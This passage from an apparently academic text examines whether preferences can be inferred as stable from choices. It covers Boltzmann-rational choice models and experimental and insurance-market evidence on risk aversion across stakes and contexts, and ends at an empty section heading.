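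The two parameters enter the formula only as a product, so choices can't separate them. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the Boltzmann formula from axioms about consistent choice and shows that no such axioms could settle β. Multiplying all rewards by α and dividing β by α gives the same policy, so Pitis calls any claim about the right temperature (1/β) "vacuous without fixing the reward scale". *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) finds the same ambiguity when several players compete, and notes that a wrong assumption about the temperature biases the scale of the inferred rewards. For instance, an observer who assumes the courier's β is 0.5 will infer a reward gap of 2 between the routes from the 27 trips in 100, when the true gap is 1.

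Observers deal with this by fixing either the scale of the rewards or the size of the noise. They commonly set the size of the noise by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead requires the reward weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so that the choices can determine both the weights and the temperature. This is also a convention. If a person came to care half as much about everything, an observer using it would report the same weights as before and say that the person had become less consistent.

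To estimate a person's β, an observer needs a reward they already know, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a "calibration reward function". For the courier, this could be the pay on two routes without gardens, one paying 10 and the other 6. If the courier takes the better-paid route on 98 trips in 100, β is about 1, and the observer can use that figure to interpret the choices that involve gardens. This assumes that the courier is equally careful in both kinds of choice.

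### What the ratio of weights can still reveal

The unknown scale matters less for comparing one consideration with another, because it cancels. Let w be the courier's weight on a unit of pay. The logarithm of the odds of going fast is β times the difference in reward, which gives 4βw + βθ. At the original rates it is −1. If pay doubles and the garden stays as it is, the courier goes fast on 95 trips in 100, and the logarithm of the odds is 3. The observer has two equations:

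4βw + βθ = −1

8βw + βθ = 3

The equations give βw = 1 and βθ = −5, so the courier dislikes crossing a garden as much as losing 5 in pay. If β were 0.5, the right-hand sides would be −0.5 and 1.5, but the ratio of θ to w would still be −5. Transport researchers likewise calculate how much travellers value their time from the ratio of the weights on time and cost. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, caution that a weight can include the effects of factors the model leaves out, so an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare.

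*The Missing Coefficients* gives the general requirement that the differences between options must vary in enough independent directions. A proportional task does not meet this requirement. If pay and gardens both double, the new equation is 8βw + 2βθ = −2, which is the old one multiplied by 2, so the observer learns nothing more about the ratio, however many deliveries the courier makes.

However, the proportional task provides a check on the model. If θ, w and β are all constant, doubling every reward must also double the logarithm of the odds, from −1 to −2, and the courier should go fast on 12 trips in 100. Any other frequency shows that something in the model is wrong.

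This check is possible only because the courier sometimes makes mistakes. A courier who never made any would take the slow route every time in both tasks, and we could infer only that the penalty for the garden is greater than 4. Skalse and colleagues observe that Boltzmann noise makes choices more informative in this way, because we can infer how much reward is lost by a mistake from how often it occurs. This inference is sound only if the noise has the form the model assumes.

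### When the payment is a gamble

The proof that scaling is harmless applies to scaling the reward, but in practice people multiply sums of money. Multiplying the money is not the same as multiplying the reward if ten times the money is worth less than ten times as much to someone.

Economists describe the worth of an amount x by a utility function u(x), and assume that a person picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the courier chooses between a sure 35 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The table shows the expected utility of each option under two utility functions, first for these amounts and then with every amount multiplied by ten.

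| Utility | Sure 35 | Even chance of 100 | Sure 350 | Even chance of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.8 | 17.2 | 19.9 | 108.5 | 125.6 |
| 1 − exp(−0.01x) | 0.295 | 0.316 | 0.970 | 0.500 |

The courier gambles at both scales with the power function x^0.8, but with the exponential function gambles when the prize is 100 and takes the sure sum when it is 1,000. In the exponential case, the courier switches once the amounts have grown by about 28 per cent.

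With the power function, multiplying every amount by k doesn't change the ranking of the gambles. Because (kx)^0.8 = k^0.8 · x^0.8, every utility, and therefore every gamble's expected utility, is multiplied by the same positive number, k^0.8. For k = 10 that number is about 6.3, as the table shows. The same proof works for any positive power. The ranking also stays the same with the logarithm, because multiplying the amounts by k adds log k to every utility.

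The courier always values the gamble at the same share of the prize. With u(x) = x^0.8, an even chance of 100 is worth as much as a sure 42, and an even chance of 1,000 is worth as much as a sure 420. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion and measure it by −x·u″(x)/u′(x), which here is 0.2 at every x.

The exponential function has constant absolute risk aversion, with −u″(x)/u′(x) equal to 0.01 at every x. An even chance of 100 is worth a sure 38, but an even chance of 1,000 is worth only 69, and no larger prize would raise this above 69.3. Utility levels off at 1, so an even chance of an enormous prize has a utility of about 0.5, the same as a sure 69.3.

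Unlike multiplying, adding the same amount to every outcome can change the courier's choice under the power function but not under the exponential one. If the courier already has a sum W and cares about total wealth W + x, the exponential utility becomes 1 − exp(−0.01W)·exp(−0.01x). The factor exp(−0.01W) is positive and the same for every outcome, so W doesn't affect the decision. W doesn't drop out of the power utility, (W + x)^0.8. If the prizes are then multiplied by k while W stays fixed, this utility becomes (W + kx)^0.8, and k no longer factors out.

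This can reverse a choice. Let W be 1,000, and let the courier with power utility choose between a sure 49 and an even chance of 100. The gamble is worth 49.8 to the courier, who takes it. When the amounts are ten times larger, the sure sum is 490 and the gamble is worth only 483, so the courier takes the sure sum. If W had also grown tenfold, to 10,000, the gamble would be worth 498 and the courier would take it again. Like the garden in the choice of route, wealth has to grow with the payments for behaviour to stay the same.

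Each courier's utility function stays fixed throughout, so none of these reversals reflects a change in what the courier wants. An observer who assumed that reward was proportional to money would have to explain the reversals by a change in preferences. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real people follow either curve as the prizes grow.

### When proportional rewards support a fixed θ

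When rewards are scaled, we can expect a person with a fixed θ to behave the same way only if the same factor applies to every option and, when the person is weighing now against later, to every step. Ignoring discounting, a courier who can deliver a parcel today for 10 or tomorrow for 12 will wait. If only today's rates go up tenfold, the courier will deliver it today.

A factor that changes over time doesn't affect a person's choices if they only compare options available at the same moment. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) reports an example in a machine that chooses scientific experiments. The information the machine gained from an experiment fell about 500-fold as it learned, but its ranking of the candidate experiments stayed similar from one round to the next, with a rank correlation above 0.85.

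The factor must also multiply every other term that affects the choice. For the courier, these terms include the dislike of the garden and any savings that affect how the courier values a gamble. To preserve how often the courier makes each choice, as well as which choice is best, the random component must be multiplied by the same factor.

Finally, the larger amounts must not cross a threshold that the smaller ones stayed below. Suppose a second courier counts the garden as only −3 and so prefers the fast route, by 7 to 6. With ten gardens and ten times the pay, the fast route should still win, by 70 to 60. But if this courier needs 60 for the rent and has no use for more, the fast route is worth only 60 − 30 = 30, and the courier goes slow. Large losses can cross a threshold too. A courier with savings of 40 can afford to risk a fine of 5, but a fine of 50 might mean selling the bicycle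 and losing the job, which the smaller fine could not cause.

When all of these conditions hold, multiplying the rewards by the same factor doesn't change the best policy. This rules out one explanation for a change in behaviour, but it doesn't prove that θ is constant. If the first courier now faces ten gardens and ten times the pay, and θ has moved from −5 to −4.5 per garden, the fast route is worth 55 and the slow route 60. Going slow is still best, so an observer who looks only at the usual route will see no sign that θ has moved. The frequencies would show a difference, because with β = 1 the courier would go fast about once in 150 deliveries, compared with once in 22,000 if θ had stayed at −5. But the frequency would also be once in 150 if θ had stayed at −5 and β had fallen by half.

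## Lotteries with the prizes scaled up

If every prize, including the sure sum, is multiplied by ten, a person with power utility who chose the gamble before will still take it, while one with exponential utility may switch to the sure sum. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested how people respond by offering them the same lotteries with prizes up to 90 times the original size.

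### The menu and the stakes

Each of 212 people, most of them students, made ten choices from a menu, each between a safe lottery and a risky one. The safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. In each row of the menu, both lotteries had the same chance of paying the higher prize, and that chance rose from row to row.

| Chance of the higher prize | Safe lottery pays on average | Risky lottery pays on average |
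|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 2 in 10 | $1.68 | $0.85 |
| 3 in 10 | $1.72 | $1.23 |
| 4 in 10 | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 in 10 | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 in 10 | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 in 10 | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 8 in 10 | $1.92 | $3.10 |
| 9 in 10 | $1.96 | $3.48 |
| 10 in 10 | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cares only about average pay makes four safe choices and then switches. More safe choices indicate greater risk aversion. If utility is a power function x^(1−r), with constant relative risk aversion r, five safe choices put r between 0.15 and 0.41, six between 0.41 and 0.68, and seven between 0.68 and 0.97. Someone with this kind of utility function, like the courier with power utility, should choose the same way at every scale.

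People first filled in the menu at these low stakes, for real money. They then filled it in with prizes 20, 50 or 90 times as large, first hypothetically and then for real, and finished with the original menu. In the 20-fold sessions, some people skipped one of the two high-stakes versions. For each real menu, Holt and Laury picked one row at random and paid out on it. People had to give up their first winnings before playing for high stakes, so that everyone started with the same amount, and nobody refused. With prizes 90 times as large, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144, and the risky one paid $346.50 or $9.

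The table gives the average number of safe choices.

| High stakes | People | Low, first time | High, hypothetical | High, real | Low, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 175 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

With real money, people became much more cautious as the prizes grew. Of the 150 who played for 20 times the original prizes, 84 made more safe choices than at low stakes and 20 made fewer. Of the 18 who played for 90 times the original prizes, six chose the safe lottery in every row where the risky one could pay as little as $9. Someone who makes seven safe choices at that scale gives up $76 in expected winnings in the seventh row alone.

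Scaling up hypothetical prizes had almost no effect on how cautious people were. Holt and Laury's participants tended to underestimate how cautious they would be with real money. Of the 93 people who made both hypothetical and real choices with prizes 20 times as large, 44 were more cautious with real money and seven were less cautious. This counts against an argument the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky gave for hypothetical questions in 1979, that people often know how they would behave in a real choice.

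An observer who asked the last group about imaginary prizes of up to $346.50, or watched them play for less than $4, would have found an average of 5.3 safe choices. The average for large real prizes was 7.2. Comparing the two methods would not have exposed the error, because both gave the same average.

### One curve for every scale

These results rule out constant relative risk aversion as a description of the group, but a fixed utility function of another shape could still produce the same choices.

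Exponential utility goes too far. If we choose its one parameter to give five safe choices at low stakes, it predicts nine at 20 times the prizes, where people made six. Holt and Laury therefore used a function that combines the power and exponential forms:

u(x) = (1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r))) / a.

Its relative risk aversion is r + a(1 − r)x^(1−r), which grows with the prize. Their estimates, r = 0.269 and a = 0.029, give a relative risk aversion of 0.30 at $2, 0.58 at $40 and 1.21 at $180. With some allowance for random error, the same function comes close to the average choices at all four scales. It describes the group, though individuals may have had different curves.

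The last column of the table also supports a fixed curve. After playing for hundreds of dollars, people went back to choosing much as they had at the start.

Low-stakes choices would not have revealed this curve. At $2, the second term contributes only 0.04 of the 0.30, so constant relative risk aversion of about 0.3 fits almost as well. At $180, it contributes 0.94 of the 1.21. An observer with only low-stakes data could therefore estimate θ carefully, assume correctly that it stays fixed, and still badly mispredict a higher-stakes choice, such as one about insurance.

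Savings explained the change for the courier, but they don't seem to explain it here. Suppose people have $1,000 and constant relative risk aversion over their total wealth. A $2 prize is such a small part of that total that they would need a true r of about 150 to show an apparent r of 0.3. Their apparent r at $180 would then be about 23, and anything above 1.37 already means at least nine safe choices. Holt and Laury credit the economist Matthew Rabin with the general point that explaining caution over small sums this way implies absurd caution over large ones.

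Greater care at higher stakes probably doesn't explain the difference either. Someone who ticks boxes at random makes five safe choices on average, so carelessness at low stakes could hide a preference for seven safe choices. But careless people would also switch back and forth between the lotteries, and such switching was only slightly more common at low stakes (6.6 per cent of choices) than at 50 and 90 times the prizes (about 5.5 per cent).

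### The dispute over the order of the tasks

Everyone who played for high stakes had already filled in the low-stakes menu. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected that this experience might have made people more cautious, regardless of the size of the prizes.

Harrison and colleagues tested this on 178 people at the University of South Carolina. 123 of them filled in the low-stakes menu and then one with ten times the prizes, while the other 55 saw only the second menu. Average relative risk aversion was 0.37 at low stakes. At ten times the prizes, it was 0.74 for people who had done the low-stakes menu first and 0.57 for those who had not. Raising the stakes therefore appeared to increase risk aversion by 0.37, but only 0.20 of that was due to the stakes themselves. Harrison and colleagues still accepted Holt and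 Laury's main conclusion that larger prizes make people more risk averse.

Holt and Laury replied in the same year with new data from 216 students at the University of Virginia, most of whom filled in only one menu. With real money, these students made an average of 5.7 safe choices at low stakes and 6.7 when the prizes were 20 times larger. With hypothetical money, the averages were 5.6 and 5.7. A further 48 students filled in both real-money menus in the original order, and their average rose from 6.1 to 7.1. Raising the real stakes therefore added one safe choice whether or not people had practised on smaller prizes.

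The experienced students made 0.4 more safe choices at high stakes than the inexperienced ones. They had also made 0.4 more safe choices on the low-stakes menu, which they filled in first, than the students who did only that menu. The high-stakes difference may therefore reflect a more cautious group rather than an order effect, and the statistical tests were inconclusive.

If Harrison and colleagues are right about order, the order effect is harder to reconcile with a fixed θ than the stakes effect. A suitably curved utility function can explain why people treat $2 and $40 differently, but no function of money alone can explain why they treat identical prizes differently depending on what they did a few minutes earlier. The observer would have to add the person's recent experience to the list of features, or treat it as affecting how people read the menu.

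### Misjudging the numbers

The choices, which we have so far taken as evidence of how people value money and risk, may partly reflect how accurately people take in the numbers. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, asked 28 people to bid for lotteries that paid an amount X with probability p and otherwise nothing. They varied p and X independently, included losses as well as gains, and presented each lottery several times to see how much a person's bids for it varied.

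For any given probability, the bids followed a simple pattern. If W is what a person is willing to pay, and pX is what the lottery pays on average, then approximately

log(W / pX) = c − b·log X,

where c and b depend on p. Since b was positive, people paid a smaller share of a lottery's average payout as the prize grew. The effect was strongest for small probabilities. Under constant relative risk aversion b would be 0.

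Khaw and colleagues explain this without assuming any taste for or against risk. In their model, people want as much money as possible on average but have only a noisy impression of the amounts and probabilities. The best response to a noisy impression is to correct it towards what one would normally expect, so people overestimate small prizes and underestimate large ones.

In a simplified version, suppose a person expects prizes of around $10 and forms a best guess, on a logarithmic scale, by giving a weight of 0.8 to the impression and 0.2 to the expectation. A prize of $100 then typically registers as 100^0.8 × 10^0.2, or about $63, while a prize of $1 registers as about $1.58. The person bids about $6.30 for a one-in-ten chance of $100, less than the average payout of $10, and 16 cents for a one-in-ten chance of $1, more than the average payout of 10 cents. This person's b is 0.2.

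Suppose the person chooses between a lottery and a sure sum instead of naming a price. The person misjudges the sure sum in the same way as the prize, so the expected $10 cancels out. In this simplified model, the person is equally likely to choose either option when the sure sum is p^(1/0.8)·X. For an even chance of $100, that is $42, the same amount the lottery was worth to the courier with utility x^0.8. An observer could easily mistake this person for the courier, even though this person has no dislike of risk. Khaw and colleagues developed this account of risk aversion in an earlier paper, *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, which describes it as "a sort of perceptual bias".

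Some of the best evidence for misperception comes from an experiment by Oprea that Khaw and colleagues describe. Participants valued receiving a fixed fraction of a sum for certain, and made much the same errors as people make when the fraction is a probability. The task involved no risk, so attitudes to risk can't explain the errors.

Misperception is a less convincing explanation of Holt and Laury's results, where people's caution over large real prizes looks more like a preference. Their participants chose between two lotteries, and Khaw and colleagues' model predicts that stakes affect such choices less than they affect bids. The real and hypothetical menus also contained the same numbers, but only the real ones made people more cautious. Real money might have made people read the numbers more carefully, but in the simplified model, careful reading would make them less risk averse because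 they would give more weight to their impressions.

Where misperception does explain behaviour, θ can stay fixed while bids change. If the person in the example moved somewhere where prizes were typically $100, their bid for a one-in-ten chance of $100 would rise from $6.30 to $10. To predict this, an observer would need to know both what the person wants and which amounts they are used to.

### Similar stakes, different procedures

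Khaw and colleagues' model implies that measured risk aversion depends on how the experimenter asks. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) had 198 students in Innsbruck each complete four common tests of risk aversion, in random order. They set the prizes so that someone who cared only about average pay could expect about €12 from each test.

The table shows what a person with a constant relative risk aversion of 0.5 would do in each task, followed by the average that Holzmeister and Stefan estimated from the students' choices.

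| Task | A person with 0.5 | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| Collect up to 100 boxes at €0.50 each, but lose everything if one contains the "bomb" | collects 33 boxes | 0.63 |
| Choose between an even chance of €15 or €5 and various sure sums | refuses a sure €8.75 but accepts €10 | 0.84 |
| Fill in Holt and Laury's menu, with five times the low prizes, in euros | makes six safe choices | 0.60 |
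| Pick one of six even-chance gambles, from a sure €9 to €24 or nothing | picks €18 or €4.50 | 0.39 |

The highest and lowest averages differ by 0.45, more than twice the 0.20 that Harrison and colleagues attributed to a tenfold increase in the prizes. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and prizes, but the procedure clearly matters a lot.

Holzmeister and Stefan also checked whether each student was consistent across tasks. Each choice implies a range for the student's relative risk aversion, and they counted two tasks as agreeing if the ranges overlapped. For example, seven safe choices on the menu imply a range of 0.68 to 0.97, while picking the gamble that pays €21 or €3 implies a range of 0 to about 0.42, so the two tasks would disagree for a student who made those choices. The four tasks make six pairs, and on average only 2.8 of them agreed.

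To interpret this number, they simulated several kinds of people. A perfectly consistent person would score 6, and people who chose at random averaged 1.3. People whose risk aversion varied moderately around a stable personal level gave answers that agreed across tasks more often than the real students' answers did. The simulation that best matched the real students gave each person one answer per task, drawn independently from the students' answers to that task, as if four different students had done the four tasks. Students who took more risk in one task did tend to take more in the others, but the correlations were only between 0.22 and 0.37.

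The students seemed to know that they were taking different risks. After each task they rated how risky their choice was, and on average they gave higher ratings in the tasks where their choices implied less risk aversion. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that it would therefore be wrong to dismiss the differences as mistakes. They also point out that we cannot test whether preferences are stable across methods without assuming that the methods measure the same preference, or the other way round. Perhaps the students' attitudes to risk depend on the kind of task, or some of the tasks also measure something else.

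Other evidence suggests that misunderstanding plays a part. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students in Bari make a choice, practise for 24 unpaid rounds, and then choose again. In each practice round they rolled a die and recorded the result and what they would have won. Some of the tasks were long menus like Holt and Laury's, and others asked for a single choice from a short list of gambles. Students who made recording mistakes while practising on the long menus tended to be more risk averse afterwards, but there was no such link for the short lists.

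This could mean that a confused person's first answers are a poor measure of preferences that were fixed all along. But students who make recording mistakes may differ from the others in other ways, and on the long menus the average choice did not change significantly with practice. Holzmeister and Stefan found almost no relationship between how consistent students were across tasks and how well they understood the tasks or handled numbers. The two findings are compatible, because misunderstanding could make a person's answers unstable within a single complicated menu task without causing them to take more risk in one kind of task than in another.

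## One household, several insurance policies

The students in Innsbruck seemed to have a different attitude to risk in each test, but the tests were unfamiliar and the sums small. Insurance lets researchers make the same comparison using decisions that people have to make anyway. A household that insures both a car and a home chooses a deductible, the part of any claim it pays itself, for each policy. Lower deductibles come with higher premiums, so each choice shows how much the household will pay to avoid a risk.

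### From a deductible to a range for risk aversion

Suppose a household can choose a deductible of $1,000, $500 or $250 on its car insurance. Going from $1,000 to $500 adds $40 to the yearly premium, and going from $500 to $250 adds another $22. The household has a 5 per cent chance of making one claim during the year, for more than $1,000 of damage. On average the first reduction saves $25 and the second $12.50, so someone who cared only about average cost would keep the $1,000 deductible, but this household picks $500.

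Assume that the household has exponential utility, with constant absolute risk aversion r, so its wealth doesn't affect the decision. It is indifferent between $500 and $1,000 when

0.05·exp(540r) + 0.95·exp(40r) = 0.05·exp(1000r) + 0.95.

The left side describes the $500 deductible with its extra $40 of premium, and the right side describes the $1,000 deductible. Solving for r gives about 0.0007, and the household must be at least that risk averse to have paid the $40. The same calculation for the $500 and $250 deductibles gives 0.0016. The household must be less risk averse than that, or it would have paid another $22 for the $250 deductible.

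Now suppose the home policy has the same deductibles at the same prices, but the chance of a claim is only 2 per cent. The household picks $500 again.

| Policy | Chance of a claim | Deductible chosen | Range for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5 per cent | $500 | 0.0007 to 0.0016 |
| Home | 2 per cent | $500 | 0.0019 to 0.0040 |

The ranges don't overlap, so no single r explains both choices. The household paid $40 on each policy to halve its deductible, but on the home policy the lower deductible saves only $10 on average.

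Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, ran a test of this kind on real households that had made three deductible choices in car and home insurance. They assumed that households maximise expected utility using their true claim rates, and that claims arrive at random at a constant average rate for each household and policy (a Poisson process). On these assumptions, they rejected the hypothesis of stable risk preferences. Many households, like the one in the table, were more risk averse about their homes than about their cars. The result held under several alternative modelling assumptions.

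### Keeping the same rank

Few people would expect perfect consistency, and rejecting it doesn't tell us how inconsistent households are. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein et al. (2012) therefore tested for a weaker kind of consistency by measuring whether people who take more risk than their coworkers in one kind of choice also do so in others.

Suppose three colleagues have an r of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 when they insure their health, and twice that when they insure their income. Their ranking stays the same even though each person's r doubles, so an observer who knew only the health figures could predict which of them would pay most for the same income insurance, but would underestimate how much each would pay.

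Einav and colleagues studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa in 2004. The employees chose how much insurance to buy for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, and wages lost to short-term and long-term disability. They also chose how to divide their 401(k) retirement plan contributions between nearly risk-free funds and riskier ones. Within each kind of choice, the options were easy to rank because they differed almost entirely in how much financial risk they left with the employee.

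A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two choices rank the employees in the same order, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drugs | 0.40 |
| Health and dental | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.23 |
| Health and retirement plan | 0.06 |

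The average correlation over all fifteen pairs was 0.19. Part of this could come from health rather than preferences, because someone who is often ill has reason to buy more of several kinds of cover. But when Einav and colleagues controlled for each employee's predicted and actual claims, the average correlation in their regressions fell only from 0.19 to 0.16.

An average correlation as low as 0.19 is possible even if each person's preferences are perfectly fixed. Suppose employees choose between two health options and two dental options. The better health cover is so cheap that only the least cautious employee turns it down, and the better dental cover is so expensive that only the most cautious employee takes it. Even if each employee has the same r in both choices, the correlation between the choices will be close to zero in a large workforce.

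Einav and colleagues therefore tested whether employees' other choices predicted each insurance choice better than demographic characteristics such as age, sex and pay did. Across the five insurance choices, the employee's other choices explained between 10 and 37 per cent of the variation, while demographics explained between 2.5 and 4.4 per cent. The other choices still predicted better after Einav and colleagues removed the most closely related one. Judged against demographics, the component of risk-taking that people carry from one insurance choice to another is substantial.

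Employees' insurance choices hardly predicted how they invested. They explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in retirement choices, a tenth of what demographics explained. The correlation between health and retirement choices was 0.08 for employees who had adjusted their portfolio during the year, and so seemed to pay attention to their investments, and 0.05 for the rest. Einav and colleagues suggest that the attentive employees may have more consistent preferences, or may just make fewer mistakes in acting on them. If they just make fewer mistakes, θ could be equally stable in both groups.

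Einav and colleagues also found that fewer than one in ten employees made six choices that would all fit a single level of risk aversion (the paper gives both 5.3 and 8 per cent). They then scaled the costs that people expect to bear by an adjustable multiplier for each kind of choice, the same for every employee. This lets the general level of caution differ between health and dental care, for example, but keeps the differences between people. The share rose to about 30 per cent. Adjusting the multiplier for the retirement plan alone raised it to 28 per cent, so most of the inconsistency in levels was between investment and insurance.

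For the five insurance choices without the retirement plan, 38 per cent of employees counted as consistent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 26 per cent of employees bought the safest option every time. With suitable multipliers, a high enough r will always explain such choices, so these employees would have counted as consistent whatever their preferences were.

### Small deductibles and large liabilities

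Alcoa's insurance options differed by broadly similar sums, from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand. *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) added choices with much larger stakes. It ranked households by their deductibles on three kinds of property insurance and by their limits on two kinds of liability insurance. A liability limit is the most that the insurer will pay if the household harms someone else. The household owes anything above the limit, so it might lose its home if it chooses badly, whereas a badly chosen deductible might cost it a few hundred dollars. Households kept their ranks across choices with stakes of the same magnitude, but not when the magnitudes were very different.

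Households rank differently in caution on deductibles than on liability, which makes it harder to correct for the size of the stakes. Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as the prizes grew, and one curve described the group well. If every household's caution grew with the stakes in the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same, and an observer could estimate the correction once and apply it to everyone. Because the ranking changes, the observer needs to know how each household's caution varies with the size of the loss, and can't learn that from deductible choices alone.

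However, each household could still have a fixed utility function, because which of two households has more reason to insure can depend on the size of the loss. Suppose one household has wealth of $200,000 and a constant relative risk aversion of 4, and another has $100,000 and a constant relative risk aversion of 1. After losing $1,000, the first household values an extra dollar 2 per cent more than before, and the second only 1 per cent more. After losing $95,000, the first values an extra dollar 13 times as much as before and the second 20 times as much, because the second has only $5,000 left. The first household therefore has more reason to insure against the small loss and the second against the large one, though neither has changed its preferences.

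The changes in rank appear to persist even after researchers account for wealth and access to credit, a finding that Barseghyan and colleagues describe as "complicating seemingly ready explanations". Both are natural explanations. For example, a household that can't borrow may struggle to find $1,000 for a repair and so choose a low deductible, even if it worries no more than its neighbours about an enormous lawsuit. But differences in wealth or credit don't seem to be enough to explain the changes.

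Claims that exceed a liability limit are also much rarer than claims for minor car damage, so choosing a liability limit differs from choosing a deductible in the probability of a loss as well as its size. People who respond differently to very small probabilities could therefore rank differently on the two choices, even if their attitudes to large and small sums were stable.

### What else could separate the two ranges

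The household with the car and the home seemed to have two levels of risk aversion, but the range for its home policy assumed that it put the chance of a claim at 2 per cent. If it believed the chance was 2.5 per cent, the two ranges would meet at 0.0016, and if it believed 5 per cent, they would be identical. Misjudging the household's belief by half a percentage point is therefore enough to create an apparent change in θ.

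Einav and colleagues' multipliers suggest that people's expectations may be much further out than that. The values that made the most employees consistent were about 0.5 for health care and drugs and 1.5 for dental care. Taken literally, these employees expected to bear half the medical costs that they really faced and one and a half times the dental costs. (The multipliers could also reflect other influences, such as how the options were presented.)

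The menu could also mislead the observer. A household that always takes the middle of three options would pick $500 on both policies and produce the ranges in the table without having thought about risk. Default options raise a similar worry. About 11 per cent of the Alcoa employees had insurance choices that all matched the defaults, but excluding these employees hardly changed the average correlation. This is reassuring about ranks, but less so about the levels of risk aversion that the 2011 test compared.

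Inertia is another possible cause. If a household chose its car deductible ten years ago and its home deductible last month, the two may differ because its savings or the prices have since changed. Alcoa's records show how strong inertia can be. The correlation between employees' health choices in 2004 and 2005, when the options stayed the same, was at least 0.85. Between 2003 and 2004, when the company replaced the options and everyone had to reconsider, it was 0.20. Einav and colleagues therefore used the 2004 choices. They also looked separately at new employees, who had made all six choices recently, and found no stronger link between insurance and investment.

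Finally, the utility function may be wrong. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* reports that the deductibles people chose when insuring their homes imply a median relative risk aversion of 108, and that their coverage limits imply a median of at least 112. These figures are close, but too high to be believable measures of how much people dislike risk. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 108 would refuse an even chance of losing 1 per cent of their wealth or gaining any amount, however large. The two medians could agree even if individual households ranked differently on the two choices, so the result doesn't conflict with the unstable ranks in the 2018 study.

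A household may instead give the chance of a loss more weight than its true probability. In the worked example, one set of preferences explains both choices if the household has no curvature in its utility but acts as if the chance of a claim were between 8 and 8.8 per cent on both policies. It will pay $40 to cut the deductible by $500, because it values that cut at more than 8 per cent of $500, which is $40. It won't pay $22 for the next $250, because it values that cut at less than 8.8 per cent of $250, which is $22.

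### Taking stability as given

This possibility led Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, to assume that each household's preferences were stable across similar policies and to use that assumption to infer those preferences. Their model has two parts, a curvature r and a function Ω that converts the true chance of a claim into the weight the household gives it.

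A single choice can't separate r from Ω. The car deductible in the example fits a household with an r of 0 that weights the chance of a claim at 8 to 8.8 per cent. It also fits a household with an r of 0.001 that weights it at 3.9 to 6.2 per cent. Each further policy adds a similar set of possibilities, and stability requires r and Ω to be the same in all of them.

Suppose that, for a given r, the household's choice of car policy implies a weight of between 8 and 8.8 per cent on a 5 per cent chance. The home policy has a coarser menu, and the household's choice from it implies a weight of between 8 and 12 per cent on a 2 per cent chance. If Ω is a single increasing function, the household can't give a 2 per cent chance more weight than a 5 per cent chance, so the weight on the 2 per cent chance must also lie between 8 and 8.8 per cent, a range one-fifth as wide. If the household used a different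 Ω for each policy, the car choice wouldn't narrow the range for the home policy.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied this to 4,170 American households that had bought car and home insurance from one company in the same year. Each household had chosen three deductibles, two for the car and one for the home. No single r could explain the choices of 541 households, even with a separate weight for each policy. Of the other 3,629, only two in five fitted ordinary expected utility with true claim rates, while four in five fitted a model with no curvature and an increasing Ω. The choices of nearly half could be explained only with distorted weights, and those of fewer than one in 20 only with curvature. The estimated weights were well above the true probabilities when those probabilities were small.

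A more flexible model will fit more households even if it is wrong. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore also used an index that scores a model lower if it could have fitted almost any choices, and the model with distorted weights still scored much higher. They also found that households' deductible choices were rank correlated across the three policies, as at Alcoa, and that the correlation came from the households that fitted a stable, increasing Ω.

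These results suggest that the 2011 rejection doesn't rule out constant preferences for most households. Most can't have one constant r if they also use their true claim rates, but most can have constant preferences if they consistently overweight small risks. That overweighting may reflect mistaken beliefs rather than a preference, though. Barseghyan and colleagues can't distinguish a household that knows the true claim rate and gives it extra weight from one that overestimates the rate, provided its estimates rise with the true rate. The difference would matter if the insurer told customers their true claim rates, because a household that had overestimated its risk might then raise its deductibles, while one that already knew the rate would have no reason to.

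Stable households don't all have the same preferences. Of the households whose three choices fitted an increasing Ω of their own, just under one in five made three choices that the single best-fitting Ω for everyone could also explain.

A model that fits every observed choice can still mispredict choices when the available policies change. In their survey *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018) imagine households that face a 5 per cent chance of losing 10,000. Suppose one of these households would pay up to 1,500 for full insurance. Curvature alone could explain this, with an r of about 0.0002, or the household could have less than half that curvature and treat the chance as 10 per cent. If a regulator then required every policy to have a deductible of 2,500, the household would pay up to about 1,340 under the first explanation but only about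 1,220 under the second. At a price of 1,280, the first model would predict a sale and the second would not, even though θ is fixed in both.

An observer can reduce this risk by relying on choices made in similar contexts. Economists often take a figure for risk aversion from the literature at large and use it to model savings, insurance or labour supply. Einav and colleagues, who say they have done this themselves, suggest using estimates from similar contexts instead.

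## Options learned in one choice and offered in another

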